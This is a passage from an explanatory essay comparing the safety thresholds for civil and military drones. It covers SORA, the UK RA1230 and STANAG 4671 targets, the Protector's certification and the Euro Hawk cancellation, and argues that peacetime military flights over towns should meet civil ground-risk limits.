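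SORA also leaves out benefits. If the drone's reconnaissance saves one soldier per 10,000 flight hours, it saves a hundred soldiers for every bystander it would kill at its original crash rate. A commander may reasonably fly it on that basis. But the flights protect soldiers by putting townspeople at risk, so the commander should still choose a route over fields if one is available.

### Civil and military decisions side by side

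| | Civil drones | Military drones |
|---|---|---|
| **Who bears the risk** | Bystanders and people in other aircraft | The same people in peacetime; in war, also friendly troops and civilians near targets |
| **Cost of delay** | Mostly money, sometimes late medical deliveries | Possibly soldiers' lives in war, much less in peacetime |
| **Is an adversary trying to cause failure?** | Rarely, and SORA leaves security to other rules | In war, constantly, with jamming, decoys and gunfire |
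| **Who signs** | The national aviation authority, with EASA for riskier designs | A military airworthiness authority for the aircraft, commanders for the mission, and senior officials for many autonomous weapons |
| **What is published** | The method, the target and the tables, but seldom an operator's evidence | Many airworthiness standards, but seldom the risk accepted for a mission or the results of weapon tests |
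| **After an accident** | The operator reports serious accidents, outside investigators may examine them, and the authority can suspend permission | The service usually investigates itself, and may keep the type flying if it needs it in combat |

The best reasons for trusting military drones at a looser threshold are the threat from an enemy and the harm that delay can cause. Both largely disappear when an air force trains at home. People under the flight path are in the same danger whether the drone belongs to an air force or a parcel company, so during this training the limits for deaths on the ground should be the same for military and civil drones.

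### When military limits are just as strict

In peacetime, military drones are often held to safety standards similar to those for civil drones or crewed military aircraft. The UK Military Aviation Authority's *RA1230* sets a design target of no more than one event leading to a death per million flying hours. SORA, a risk assessment method for civil drones, uses the same number but counts only deaths among uninvolved people. Australia applies its system-safety requirements for crewed military aircraft to new certified military drones, with a few adjustments.

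A military limit can also be much stricter than a civil one. A small civil drone at level III may enter service after test flights showing only that it loses control no more than once in 1,000 hours. STANAG 4671 allows each catastrophic failure condition no more than once in a million hours. The difference is mostly due to size, because a civil drone as large as a Reaper would also need a type certificate to fly over a city.

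The Royal Air Force has used both kinds of threshold. It flew its Reapers only overseas. It wanted their replacement, the Protector, to be able to fly in Britain as well, and the manufacturer designed it to meet STANAG 4671. In 2025, Britain's military regulator certified the Protector to fly without geographic restrictions, including over populated areas.

In 2013 Germany cancelled the Euro Hawk, a large surveillance drone, after spending about half a billion euros on it. Getting approval to fly it in European airspace would have cost up to €600 million more. The military still needed the aircraft, but Germany wasn't at war and couldn't justify flying it over its own citizens on weaker evidence of safety than approval required.

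Armed forces accept lower safety thresholds than civil operators in combat and for the loss of the aircraft itself, but often not for peacetime flights over towns. The greatest danger is that a drone approved for a war zone will later fly at home under the same approval. Before it flies over a town, the air force should recalculate the ground risk using the town's population and the drone's actual crash rate. If the risk is too high, the drone should fly only over empty land or sea.
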